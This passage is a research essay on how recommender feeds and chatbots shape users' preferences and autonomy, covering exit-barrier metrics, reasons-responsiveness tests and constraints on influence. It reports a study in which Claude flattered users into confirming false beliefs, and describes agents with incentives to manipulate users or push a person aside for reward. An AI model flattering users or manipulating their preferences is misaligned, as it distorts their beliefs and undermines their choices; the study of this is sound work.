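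Third, it looks for a stretch in which her score starts above the upper threshold and ends below the lower one, and adds up the scores in between.

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya's horror score | 11 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

Maya's score is above 10 in the first month and below 2 in the sixth, so her barrier is 8 + 6 + 5 + 3 = 22. If her scores had been 11, 6 and 1, her barrier would have been only 6. The average over all such stretches gives the barrier for horror, and the average over categories gives the barrier for the whole recommender.

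Rakova and Chowdhury suggest that a site could show people these numbers and alert them when one gets too high. Bob could use that alongside a report on how his viewing had changed. They call their measure a proxy and accept that a full measurement would require comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise.

This measure is rough. Its formula leaves out recommendations because MovieLens does not publish what it showed each user, so Maya's slow decline might mean that the site kept offering her horror films or that she gradually lost interest in them. The score also mixes how much people watch with how much they enjoy it. Someone who gives one star to each of ten pure horror films gets a score of 10, the same as someone who gives five stars to each of two. A person who rates more films will also tend to have a higher barrier for that reason alone.

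### Twenty years of Amazon ratings

In *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, Rystrøm (2023) applied the measure to a commercial system to test the theory that companies profit from predictable customers, so they have a reason to make preferences harder to change. The data were roughly 51 million ratings of books on Amazon by some 15 million users from 1998 to 2018. Amazon's books had no relevance scores, so Rystrøm estimated them from how often categories occurred together. A thriller would count as partly relevant to horror if books were often in both categories.

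The analysis covered 50,626 users who had made more than 20 ratings and had gone from above the upper threshold to below the lower one, since the barrier could be measured only for users who made that move. Rystrøm fitted a mixed-effects model, a regression that gives each user and each category its own baseline, so that an unusually slow-changing user or category distorts the trend less. The model predicts the logarithm of the barrier from the year and the number of ratings the user made during the stretch.

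The barrier grew by an estimated 1.8% a year, which compounds to about 43% over 20 years. The 1.8% estimate stayed the same when Rystrøm removed the categories that fitted the model badly.

Rystrøm concludes that it became harder for these users to change their preferences, but says the study is no "smoking gun" for manipulation. Amazon learns mainly from what people browse and buy, and only a little from ratings. People on Amazon also write reviews to help other shoppers, whereas MovieLens users rate films to get recommendations. There are few observations from the early years, which makes a long-term trend harder to estimate.

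The evidence is even weaker for judging the recommender. Most users contributed a single observation, so the trend mostly compares different people in different years, and the people who rated books on Amazon in 2018 were quite unlike those who did in 1998. Amazon introduced its method of recommending similar items in 1998, the year the data begin, so the data include no earlier period for comparison. The 43% rise could come from better recommendations, a bigger catalogue, longer series of novels or a change in reviewing habits, and ratings alone are not enough to separate these causes.

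A deeper problem is that Barrier-to-Exit is measured only for people who leave. A reader who has given five stars to romances every month for 20 years has no Barrier-to-Exit, but if a recommender trapped her, she is the person it is most important to count. Excluding people like her can even move the average in the wrong direction. Suppose six out of ten romance readers leave with a barrier of 20 each, and four never leave. The average is 20. If the site then makes leaving easier, and two of the four leave with a barrier of 60 each, the average rises to 30 even though more people have left.

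When patients are still alive at the end of a trial, medical researchers count them as having survived at least that long. A measure of exit could similarly count loyal readers as having stayed at least as long as the study lasted. It would still not distinguish a trapped reader from one who loves romances. Telling them apart would require varying what the site recommends. Rystrøm suggests testing the system with automated accounts, as Hosseinmardi and colleagues did on YouTube. That would show whether a user's profile can be changed back, but not whether a user's tastes can recover, because automated accounts have no tastes.

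### Learning is hard to undo too

Someone might object that people can't undo most of what they learn either, and are glad of it. If a woman's feed teaches her to recognise fraudulent emails, she will probably never go back to trusting them. Under a rule that penalised lasting change, her feed would score lower than one that made her crave celebrity gossip for a week.

The objection is right that an influence isn't bad just because it is permanent. In the model of the 1,000 Bobs, a return rate of 2% could mean that people are stuck or that they have learned something. We therefore can't tell from the return rate whether an influence was good or bad. For example, Diana's enthusiasm for exercise might well fade faster than Bob's belief that the moon landing was faked.

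But a user who can't return to an earlier state may still be able to change again. A listener who discovered jazz through a streaming app can't return to never having heard it, but she can stop playing it and soon have a feed without it. Learning usually leaves people with more options than they had. A woman who learns French can still speak English. Bob's conversion may have left him with fewer options, if it taught him to distrust every newspaper that could correct him. Ordinary learning can also remove an option, since someone who knows how a detective novel ends can never read it fresh, but few people would want protection from losses like that.

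The reversibility condition makes more sense if it requires that users remain able to move away from what a recommender led them to, rather than return to who they were before. A platform can meet much of this requirement directly by offering resets that keep the user's own instructions, listing the accounts the app led them to follow, and quickly removing abandoned interests from the feed.

A platform can at least test whether changes in the users themselves are reversible. Before giving a new ranking system to everyone, it could switch the system on and then off for a small group of volunteers, an experiment nobody has run on X's users. If the volunteers' tastes drifted back within a month or two of the switch-off, a mistake would do little lasting harm. If they didn't, the platform would need much better reasons to think the change was welcome before causing it in millions of people.

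## Whether users still respond to reasons

The reasons-responsiveness condition is one way to tell learning from conversion. It concerns whether a user would still change their mind if given good reason to. Someone whose feed taught her to recognise fraudulent emails may never trust them again, just as Bob may never again believe in the moon landing. But she would open a suspicious email if her bank confirmed by phone that it was genuine, whereas Bob might dismiss any confirmation of the landing as part of the plot.

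### Same way of deciding, different reasons

The idea comes from John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's philosophical work on what kind of control people need over an action to be morally responsible for it. Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, imagines turning his car to the right, unaware that a fault in the steering would have taken him right whatever he did. He could not have gone left, but he still guided the car. Fischer and Ravizza call this *guidance control* and think it is all the control that responsibility requires. It depends on how an action came about, not on what else the person could have done, which makes it useful for thinking about feeds. Users can nearly always close the app, but that shows little about how the feed affects them.

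A person has guidance control only if they decide in a way that responds to reasons. The test is to keep the way of deciding fixed, change the reasons, and see whether the choice changes. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, give the example of someone who buys a $50 ticket to hear the Los Angeles Philharmonic. The question is whether the same person, deciding in the same way, would have seen that $5 million was too much. Their judgments about different prices also have to make sense together. Someone who balked at $5 million but saw no problem with $6 million would not count as responsive.

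Fischer and Ravizza distinguish *receptivity*, which is recognising reasons, from *reactivity*, which is acting on them. A person must recognise reasons, including some moral ones, across an understandable range of situations, but it is enough that they would act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise in one possible situation. Fischer and Ravizza argue that one is enough because anyone who can act on one such reason can act on any of them.

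This threshold is too low for judging a recommender. A woman scrolling at two in the morning knows she has to get up at six. If she would put the phone down for a thousand dollars, she is reactive enough to meet the threshold, and almost any feed would leave its users at least that reactive. Critics have attacked the argument behind the threshold, and Todd and Tognazzini report that Fischer now thinks the theory can survive without it. It is more useful to judge a feed by how strongly its users respond to reasons than by whether they could respond at all.

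Todd and Tognazzini's own objection is about receptivity. They imagine Tony, who recognises that other people's pain is a reason not to slap them but cannot see that yours is. Tony responds to reasons in general, but it seems unfair to blame him for slapping you, because he cannot recognise the one reason that applies. In the same way, Bob might be sensible about his mortgage, diet and car but unable to accept anything as evidence that astronauts reached the moon. One possible fix is to require that people be able to recognise the reasons present in the particular case. A measure of Bob's responsiveness would likewise have to be based on the choices his feed influences, because an average over his whole life would hide the problem.

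Fischer holds that even full responsiveness to reasons is not enough, because secret brain stimulation could make someone respond to them in the right pattern. He also requires that the way of deciding be the person's own, which is close to what procedural accounts of autonomy require of preferences.

### Influence that nobody intends

In *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, Graff (2025) applies reasons-responsiveness to social media through the story of Alice, who spends an evening on a fictional platform called Sharely. She scrolls past photos of friends at parties and grows dissatisfied with staying at home. Then an advert for concert tickets appears, and she buys two for a band she vaguely likes. Sharely's algorithm showed her the advert at that moment because it had learned that people like Alice tend to click on such adverts after seeing such photos, especially in the evening.

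The standard accounts of manipulation, by the philosophers Robert Noggle and Marcia Baron, make it hard to say that Sharely manipulated Alice, because they require an intention or at least a bad attitude towards the other person. There is good reason for this requirement. If Alice's friend Brandon had happened to invite her to the concert at the same moment, she would have been in just as poor a state of mind to decide, but he would not have manipulated her, because he would have had no idea how she was feeling.

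It is hard to find anyone who has the intention in Sharely's case. Philosophers mostly explain a group's intentions in terms of its members' intentions, and a company controls its public statements too carefully for them to reveal much. Each employee may be able to truthfully deny intending the result, even if the company as a whole could have foreseen it. Graff thinks critics of platforms should not base their argument on the algorithm itself having intentions, because that idea is too controversial.

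Pepp and colleagues (2022) try to keep the word "manipulation" without requiring a mental state. They propose that a behaviour can be manipulative only if its tendency to have a certain influence helps to explain why it occurs. Sharely showed the advert when it did because adverts shown at such times get clicks, whereas Brandon would have sent his message whatever Alice's mood. Graff likes this proposal but objects that people usually can't explain why a deep neural network produced a particular output. The objection is fair for a single advert but weaker for a whole system, since the training objective explains in general terms why the adverts that get clicks keep appearing.

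Graff proposes judging influence by risk instead of intent. On this *autonomy risk view*, an influence is wrong if it predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk and whoever exerts it could refrain, unless something outweighs the wrong. The view is modeled on negligence. A landlord who exposes tenants to asbestos has wronged them even if no one can prove that the building caused a given tenant's cancer. Focusing on risk also makes a claim of wrongful influence easier to support with evidence, because experiments can measure a feed's average effect but not its effect on a particular user.

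Graff answers the objection that people often decide badly without an algorithm by arguing that autonomy comes in degrees. Graff's complaint is only that a feed leaves people substantially less autonomous than they would otherwise be.

### Alice's French lessons

The first of Graff's two conditions for autonomy is reasons-responsiveness, in a slightly stricter form than Fischer and Ravizza's. People must be able, often enough, to act on considerations that actually count in favour of what they are doing. A man who goes to a dentist to have his toothache treated is not acting on such a consideration if the dentist bribed her way through dental school, because he is mistaken in thinking his motive is a good reason.

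The second condition is *personal coherence*, which means that people's decisions fit their broader commitments and plans. Suppose Alice had decided to spend her free evenings learning French. The concert might be a good reason to go out, and she might respond to it reasonably. Going out once would hardly matter, but if the feed shows her a new reason to go out every time she feels insecure, she may never learn French, and she may come to feel that she did not choose the way she lives.

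A feed can undermine either condition in two ways, which gives four cases. It can damage the user's ability to meet the condition, or it can create circumstances in which even a capable person is likely to fail.

| | Reasons-responsiveness | Personal coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Damages the ability | Weakens people's ability to deliberate or to tell truth from falsehood | Wears down the self-esteem people need to stick to their plans |
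| Creates bad circumstances | Presents falsehoods or misleading claims as reasons | Tempts people when a passing mood makes a reason seem stronger than it is |

Alice's evening belongs in the bottom right. Sharely could have produced her insecurity or merely detected it, and Graff thinks either can be a problem. Playing on someone's feelings is not always wrong. In an example of Noggle's, a friend vividly describes starving children to get him to take their suffering seriously, which seems fine. Graff changes the example so that Noggle has already decided, after long thought, to give his limited money to wildlife, and the friend knows it. A considerate friend would then hold back, but an algorithm trained on clicks would not, and it can detect signs of mood, such as scrolling and cursor movements, that a friend would miss.

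The need for coherence is also why explaining individual recommendations doesn't solve everything. If Sharely told Alice "Your activity suggests you want livelier evenings" and she agreed on reflection, her choice would be more responsive to reasons, but it could still mean another evening without French.

Graff presents these as risks that the design of algorithms makes likely, and leaves most of the evidence to later work. Research on social media and self-esteem, for instance, is inconclusive. Graff also admits having no "clear-cut criteria" for recognising wrongful influence, and doubts that anyone can supply them. The four cases also overlap, because it is often unclear whether someone acted for a reason that doesn't fit her plans or for no reason at all. A regulator could use the account to choose which platforms to investigate, but would need more definite criteria before fining any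 of them.

### Whose reasons count?

Suppose Bob's feed has made him stop caring whether his theories are true, as long as they are exciting. If he discovers that someone forged the evidence for them, is that still a reason for him to give them up?

The philosopher Bernard Williams held that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead them to it from their existing motives. A man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes petrol for gin has no reason to drink the petrol, because his wish to drink it rests on a false belief. But Williams's view does make reasons relative to the person. *Internal and external reasons* (Harrison and Craig, 1998) explains that, on this view, someone has a reason to act justly only if they want to be just, and a reason to care about the distant future only if they are disposed to be prudent.

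Parfit (1997) argues in *Reasons and motivation* that all reasons are external, meaning that they do not depend on a person's motives in the way Williams claims. On Williams's view, a teenager who stays up every night with his phone and doesn't care about his health at fifty may have no reason to stop, whereas on Parfit's view he has one, and his indifference is part of what is wrong.

Graff stays neutral between them, which is reasonable in a general theory, but anyone who applies the condition to a real feed has to take a position. Rydenfelt, Lehtiniemi and colleagues (2025) make this point about personalised news in *Autonomy and Algorithms*. Personalisation could make readers more responsive to reasons by bringing them information that bears on their lives. To judge whether it has, someone must decide what truly is a reason, and in journalism that raises an old argument about paternalism.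 A company or government that draws up the list of reasons is partly deciding what people should care about, while a list drawn up by users may reflect concerns that the feed gave them.

The disagreement matters less for everyday choices. Most people want to believe what is true, avoid wasting money and reach the goals they have set themselves. Williams can count these considerations as reasons because people care about them, and Parfit can count them whether people care or not, so a test of whether users still respond to reasons could begin with them.

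### A variation test

Fischer and Ravizza imagine varying the reasons, but researchers could vary them in an experiment. They would take a choice that a feed influences and randomly change both considerations users should care about, such as accuracy, cost and relevance to a stated goal, and factors they should not care about, such as position, timing and mood. Then they would compare the effects of each.

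A hypothetical app recommends online courses and asks new users what they want to learn. Researchers randomly assign users to a feed ranked for engagement or to a plain one, and vary the details of the courses in both. The figures below are invented and show how many percentage points each change to a course's details adds to the share of people who enrol.

| Change to the recommendation | Plain feed | Engagement feed |
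|---|---|---|
| Course fits the user's stated goal | +9 | +4 |
| Price is $20 instead of $40 | +6 | +5 |
| Description is accurate, not exaggerated | +5 | +1 |
| Course appears first instead of tenth | +4 | +9 |
| Course appears at 11 p.m. instead of 11 a.m. | +1 | +6 |
| Course follows posts that make people feel left out | +1 | +5 |

In the plain feed, the first three rows add up to 20 points and the last three to 6, so considerations that should matter make up 77% of the total effect. In the engagement feed, the sums are 10 and 20, so that share is 33%. Both feeds might still sell the same number of courses to equally satisfied people, and so score the same on a preference-based target.

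The percentages mean little by themselves because they depend on the size of the changes tested. If the researchers had compared $20 with $400, price would have had a much larger effect and both feeds would have looked better. There is therefore no natural pass mark, and the fair comparison is between feeds tested with identical changes. The separate rows matter because a single score would hide which changes users respond to. Users of the engagement feed respond to price almost as much as the others do but, like Tony, they hardly notice whether a description is accurate.

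Sorting the considerations is harder than it looks in the table. If an app usually ranks courses well, a course's top ranking is evidence of quality, and users are sensible to follow it. The researchers could tell users that today's order is random and measure how much of the position effect remains. Timing is also ambiguous, because 11 p.m. may be when busy parents have time to think about a course.

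The test also has to leave the user's way of deciding unchanged, and Fischer relies on intuition to judge whether it does. A large red warning that a description is exaggerated might jolt a half-asleep user into careful thought, and her response would then not show how she decides while scrolling. The changes should therefore appear where such information normally would, in the price line or the description.

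A second round outside the app would help to distinguish the rows of Graff's table. People from both groups would choose from the same courses on a plain printed list. If the engagement group now noticed exaggeration as well as the other group, the feed had only put them in bad circumstances, and a redesign might be enough. If they still missed it, the feed may have damaged their ability to notice it, which would be more serious and probably slower to fix. Personal coherence would take longer to measure, because researchers would have to follow people for months and count how many of their choices fitted their goals, allowing for goals they had deliberately given up.

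### Evidence that covers part of the test

Experiments on ranked lists come closest to testing whether users respond to reasons. For *In Google We Trust* (2007), Bing Pan and colleagues reordered some Google results without telling the students who were searching, and tracked their eyes. The students strongly favoured links near the top, even when the summaries of those links were less relevant. When the order was poor, they looked harder but still succeeded less often. So relevance affected them, but position could partly override it. The students had good grounds to trust Google's usual order, so the study can't show whether they were following a sensible rule of thumb or failing to respond to reasons.

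*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports two parallel experiments on the real X feeds of 1,256 people during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Participants used X through a browser extension. A language model scored political posts for eight hostile or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for partisan violence, and flagged any post that expressed at least four. After three days without changes, the extension spent a week moving flagged posts far down some participants' feeds. In the other experiment, it added flagged posts from fellow participants' feeds. Each experiment had a control group whose feeds the extension left unchanged.

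The preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), reports that people who saw fewer of these posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party than their control group, on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees cooler. While scrolling, the first group was about 5 points less angry and the second about 5 points angrier. The differences in emotion were no longer significant in the survey after the experiment. When asked whether the extension had affected their experience, 74% of participants said they had noticed no effect.

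Posts can contain evidence that gives people a reason to change their views. Someone who reads that the opposing party has tried to block a fair election has a reason to think less of it, if the report is true. The party's conduct did not differ between the experimental groups, which suggests that something other than reasons moved participants, but they may have been responding to evidence in the posts. Piccardi and colleagues varied how much hostile material people saw but not whether it was accurate, so the experiment can't show whether participants would have discounted false accusations. A further experiment could test this by sorting the posts into confirmed and debunked claims and adding only one kind to each person's feed.

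A platform could easily overlook such an effect. In the experiment, reposts, likes and time on X did not change significantly, so a company that watched only engagement would not have noticed that its ranking was changing how people felt about their neighbours.

Chatbots influence people through conversation instead of ranking, which leaves a record of how they reach a judgement. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, from one week in December 2025. An AI model rated each relevant conversation, from none to severe, for its potential to distort three things:

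- *beliefs about reality*, for example when Claude confirms a user's theory that the government is spying on them;
- *value judgements*, as when a user lets Claude decide whether a partner is a bad person;
- *actions*, as when a user sends romantic messages that Claude wrote word for word.

The most common severe rating was for potential to distort beliefs, which applied to 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe ratings of any kind were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%, than in those about software, at under 1%. Flattery was the usual way beliefs became distorted. Users looked for confirmation, Claude gave it, and they built on it. Few tested the belief against anything else.

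In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. This was true even when users had apparently adopted a false belief and acted on it. When users had acted against their own values on Claude's advice, approval was well below average, often because they had come to regret what they had done. People can evidently notice that a message "wasn't me" more easily than they can notice that a belief is false, so ratings are least useful for detecting false beliefs.

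These categories resemble Graff's two conditions, false beliefs and actions that don't fit a person's values. But the ratings mostly measure the potential for distortion. Sharma and colleagues saw single conversations, without knowing what the users valued or what they did next. They found signs of actual distortion of beliefs in only 0.048% of conversations, which they consider a likely underestimate. They also didn't vary the reasons users were given, so if a woman accepts Claude's verdict that her boyfriend is manipulative, we can't tell from the transcript whether she would have accepted the opposite verdict just as readily. An experiment could give people strong or weak evidence in a flattering or neutral tone and test whether the strength of the evidence or the tone influenced them more.

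### Tastes that need no reasons

Much of what people value does not come from reasons. People don't usually come to love a song by weighing reasons for and against it, and a listener who cannot say why she likes jazz has done nothing wrong. If the condition required every preference to rest on reasons, a music app would violate it by introducing people to music they enjoy.

The condition applies to choices, however, and a taste can be a reason for a choice even if the person has no reasons for the taste. The concertgoer needs no argument for liking the Philharmonic, but she would still refuse to pay $5 million to hear it, and the jazz fan still turns the volume down when the baby falls asleep. Graff makes a similar allowance for commitments. Alice may take up French with only a vague feeling that it might be a good idea, as long as she then keeps at it or knowingly gives it up.

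The test would have to be different for music. The list for online courses counted mood as a bad reason for a choice, but feeling sad is a good reason to choose a sad song, and accuracy hardly matters. Researchers would need a separate list for each kind of choice, and it would be safer to ask users in advance which reasons belong on it than to guess.

The drawback of this defence is that it leaves changes in taste outside the condition. A streaming service could spend a year moving its listeners towards music that is cheaper to license. They would still turn the music down when a baby was sleeping and refuse overpriced tickets, so their choices would respond to reasons as well as before. Anyone who objected would have to point to the secrecy of the change or to how far the service had shifted listeners' tastes.

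## Limits on how far a system may move its users

A streaming service that moves its listeners towards cheaper music could keep listening time as its goal and still accept a limit on how far their tastes may shift along the way. A delivery company does something similar when it plans the fastest routes that keep within the speed limit. In the language of optimisation, listening time is the objective and the limit is a *constraint*:

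choose the policy with the highest preference score, as long as influence ≤ limit.

A less strict method is a penalty, which subtracts points from the system's score for each unit of influence. The system will still influence users when it gains more points than it loses. If shifting a listener's tastes loses 1 point and gains 2 from extra listening, the system will do it, whereas a constraint would rule the shift out however large the gain. Both methods need a way to measure influence.

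### Influence compared with what?

Tastes change without any help from software, so a platform can't measure its influence by comparing what people want in January with what they want in December. In their 2024 paper on Bob, Carroll and colleagues instead compare how a person's preferences develop under the system with how they would have developed under a baseline policy, which for them means doing nothing at every step. If π is the system's policy and π₀ the baseline, the system influences the person when

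P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π₀),

meaning that some sequence of evaluative states θ becomes more or less likely than it would have been.

This definition counts preventing a change as influence, so it covers a feed that keeps showing a 25-year-old what he liked at 15, if his tastes would otherwise have changed. It also applies whether or not the influence is welcome, so an app that gets someone to love French films influences her, just as a feed full of conspiracy theories influences Bob.

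### Penalising the shift

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, want designers to predict how a recommender will change users' preferences before releasing it. They train a neural network on records of what earlier systems showed people and what those people chose. The network estimates a user's current preferences, simulates a choice from the new recommender's next list, adds that choice to the user's history and repeats the process. The method requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, since nobody can observe preferences directly.

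"Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems" (Carroll et al., 2022) treats two outcomes as fairly safe, without trying to say which shifts are bad. Either the user's preferences stay as they were at the start, or they change as they would under a recommender that picks items at random. The random recommender stands in for having no recommender. Ideally, the comparison would be with a user who could take in all the available content and choose freely, but no such user exists to provide the data.

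Each item that a user chooses then gets three scores, and the system maximises their weighted sum:

score by current preferences + ν₁ × score by initial preferences + ν₂ × score by preferences under random recommendations.

The weights ν₁ and ν₂ determine how much the safe developments count. In a simulation with equal weights, two recommenders trained by reinforcement learning got these average totals per user.

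| Preferences used for scoring | Trained on engagement alone | Trained on all three scores |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The engagement-trained system led people to enjoy items that had slightly negative value by their initial preferences. The other system served people well by both their initial and their later preferences. It got about 30% less engagement, a loss that Carroll and colleagues call slight but few companies would.

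These figures use the simulated users' true preferences. When the researchers used the trained network's estimates instead, the penalised system still did better, but the estimates understated the shift. For the engagement-trained system, the gap between its score under users' current preferences and its score under the preferences they would have had with random recommendations was 8.58, while the network's estimate was 3.53. Such estimates may be good enough for choosing between two recommenders, but a platform that used them to enforce a fixed limit could reach more than twice that limit without noticing.

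The random recommender also shifted the simulated users' preferences, but in the opposite direction from the engagement-trained system. A baseline is therefore another course that preferences might take, and someone has to decide that it is acceptable.

### Removing the reason to influence

Another approach is to remove the system's incentive to change people. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, apply it to anything they call *delicate*, meaning that it is easy to manipulate and hard to say how it should be. Users' preferences are a typical case. Their system evaluates an action using the preferences users would have developed under a default policy, instead of those the action would cause. The action can still change users, but the change does not affect how the system evaluates it.

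Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. It gets 1 point for taking the long way and 10 for the short way, but a person is standing on the short path, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and collects 10 points. Farquhar and colleagues' agent calculates as if the person will still be standing there whatever it does, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent uses the short path. Likewise, a recommender trained this way would serve a new interest in astronomy that a user had picked up from a colleague, but would have no incentive to create that interest itself.

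The method worked less well in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users became more interested in whatever they saw. It slowed the drift in their preferences but did not stop it, and accuracy did not noticeably fall. Even random recommendations caused some drift. An accurate recommender often shows people the same topics, and in this simulation that was enough to change their preferences.

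The approach therefore protects people only if influence is harmless when the system gains nothing from it. Farquhar and colleagues call this property *stability*. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right spots but stays shut if they fumble with it or use it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically while others pull them in many directions. But they describe a case in which the content that most interests a user, given his present views, would also radicalise him. A recommender would then radicalise him even if it gained nothing from doing so. Graff's argument about Sharely applies here, because a platform that could foresee the harm would be putting users' autonomy at risk whatever its incentives.

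Another difficulty is that the method requires the system to estimate what would happen if it took an action but the user's preferences developed as if it had not. Nobody can run that experiment on a person beyond a single step, so designers would have to rely on a simulation and its assumptions.

### Forbidding influence, or requiring unanimity

Two of the objectives in the 2024 paper are stricter. One maximises the user's satisfaction at each moment but allows only policies under which preferences develop exactly as they would under the baseline. The other, called *ParetoUD*, permits influence if every possible version of the person would accept it. For every evaluative state θ that the person could reach, the policy must satisfy

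expected total by θ's scores under π ≥ expected total by θ's scores under π₀.

ParetoUD selects a passing policy such that any other passing policy that is better for some versions of the person is worse for others.

Both rules protect Bob. Showing him any conspiracy content would change him, which breaks the no-influence rule. It also fails the unanimity test because, by his original preferences, doing nothing is worth 30 points over three steps, while showing him one conspiracy video and then stopping is worth −80. But Diana's preferences when she is tired can also veto a change, so her trainer must let her stay on the couch.

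In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the no-influence rule allowed only inaction, and they expect the same of ParetoUD in many settings. The no-influence rule excludes even changes that everyone would welcome, and nearly anything worth recommending might change somebody a little. ParetoUD gives a veto to every self that any policy could produce, including selves who will probably never exist. For example, a cycling video would have to be acceptable to a version of the user who has come to hate cyclists. The more ways a feed can change people, the more likely one of these selves is to object.

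Carroll and colleagues think if a system can do nothing that is unambiguously good, its designers should perhaps ask whether to build it at all. That is reasonable advice for a new product, but a rule that allows limited influence would be more practical for a feed that millions of people already use.

### Five limits at once

Kanwal and Tran propose a rule of this kind. Their system estimates the person's well-being from behaviour, feedback and language, and aims to improve it over the whole interaction, subject to five constraints on how it may do so.

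| Constraint | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Σ γᵗ D(θₜ, sₜ) ≤ ε₁ | Conflict among a person's wants, goals, identity and values stays below a set total |
| Reflective endorsement | D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε₂ | The person, as they are at the end, is not too dissatisfied with what happened |
| Bounded influence | Σ Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every t | Preferences stay close to their baseline course |
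| Epistemic integrity | E[error at t + 1] ≤ error at t | Factual beliefs that affect preferences are not expected to become less accurate |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | None given | The less sure the system is of what the person wants, the more options it keeps open |

D measures conflict in the first row and dissatisfaction in the second, sₜ is the situation at time t, and τ is the history up to the final time T. The factor γ, which is at most 1, can give later conflicts less weight. Δ(t) is the gap between the person's expected preferences under the system and under the baseline. The other symbols are limits that someone has to choose.

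For epistemic integrity, Kanwal and Tran suggest measuring forecasts with tools such as the Brier score, which squares the difference between a person's stated probability and the truth. By the same arithmetic, if Bob first thinks there is a 10% chance that the moon landing was faked, his error is 0.1² = 0.01. If his feed raises that to 60%, his error rises to 0.36 and the feed breaks the constraint. The constraint covers only factual mistakes, not moral disagreements, and Kanwal and Tran advise caution where evidence is limited.

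Researchers usually measure empowerment by how strongly a person's actions affect what happens next, a measure similar to the reachability of items in a feed. Kanwal and Tran add that people need to remain able to change their beliefs and values, but they leave the formula for this to later work.

Bounded influence and epistemic integrity are criteria for the process, and an auditor can check them against a comparison group or against the evidence without asking whether the user is happy with the result. Reflective endorsement depends entirely on the user's later preferences, and inner coherence depends on them too, because it is judged by whatever wants and values the person has at each moment. If a woman scrolls until two in the morning and wishes she would stop, a feed can reduce the conflict by letting her sleep or by convincing her that sleep matters less than she thought.

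Empowerment is a condition on the process because it concerns people's options, but it constrains the system less as its estimate of what they want becomes more certain. A feed that made its users more predictable would therefore weaken the constraint on itself.

After his conversion, Bob endorses what happened, and his wants and values may agree perfectly, so the feed could satisfy the two constraints that depend on his own attitudes. It would still violate epistemic integrity, and probably bounded influence. Diana's trainer might also exceed the influence limit, but it need not give her any false beliefs. Epistemic integrity can therefore distinguish two cases that are identical in Carroll and colleagues' model, because it depends on facts about the world that the scores leave out. It would not help with the streaming service, whose listeners can come to prefer cheaper music without believing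 anything false.

### Spending an influence budget

Bounded influence is the easiest of the five to measure. Suppose a video app offers people the same choice every month between a short clip and a documentary on the same subject. A comparison group makes the choice too. The invented figures below show the share of each group that picks the clip.

| Month | Baseline | System | Gap | Running total |
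|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.34 |

If the budget B is 0.30 and the cap δ is 0.15, the app exceeds both in the third month. The small rise in the baseline doesn't count against the app, since people were moving towards clips anyway.

Kanwal and Tran's formula limits the size of the gap at each moment, although they describe the cap as a limit on the speed of change. In this example the gap never grows by more than 0.07 in a month, so a speed limit of 0.15 a month would not have stopped the app. Under their formula, an app could open a gap of 0.14 overnight and stay under the cap, while one that moved people by 0.01 a month would break it in month 16. To limit speed, the rule would have to cap the change in the gap from one month to the next.

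How much of the budget a shift uses also depends on how long it lasts. A gap of 0.05 that opens in the first month and then stays the same uses 0.35 over seven months, even though the app has stopped moving anyone further. A gap of 0.15 that closes after one month uses only 0.15. Counting this way favours reversible influence, which may be desirable, but it also makes a budget meaningless without a stated period.

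The formula can also miss polarization. It compares expected preferences, which a platform would have to estimate from groups of users because it can't observe the same person under both versions. If half of the users moved from 0.30 to 0.10 and the other half to 0.50, the average would still be 0.30 and the gap would be zero. A platform could therefore push two halves of its audience in opposite directions without using any of its budget. To detect this, it would need to compare the spread of preferences as well as the average, or calculate separate gaps for different kinds of user.

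### How the baseline changes the verdict

The comparison group in the example could be people without the app, people with a chronological feed, or people with a feed they had set up themselves. Each group would probably make different choices. Suppose the app's own figures stay at 0.35, 0.42 and 0.50.

| Baseline | Share choosing the clip | Total gap | Largest gap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
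| No app | 0.30, 0.31, 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.18 | Breaks both limits |
| Chronological feed | 0.33, 0.37, 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.09 | Within both limits |
| Feed chosen by the user | 0.28, 0.25, 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.28 | Breaks both limits |

The app does best against the chronological feed because that feed is also full of clips, so the comparison doesn't count any influence the two share. It does worst against the feeds people set up themselves because, in this example, many people asked for longer videos.

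Comparing the app with no app comes closest to measuring its total influence, but if the comparison group turns to a rival app, the study measures only the difference between the two apps' effects. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline without intervention is inadequate where existing preferences reflect harms such as addiction. If a feed helped a gambler stop, that change would count toward the limit on its influence. Kanwal and Tran also suggest that the right comparison for educational software might be a human tutor.

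A chronological feed is easier to provide, and several platforms already offer one. But the recommender may already have influenced what appears in it. For example, people in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment followed some accounts because of X's algorithm. Using such a feed as the baseline would hide part of the algorithm's effect.

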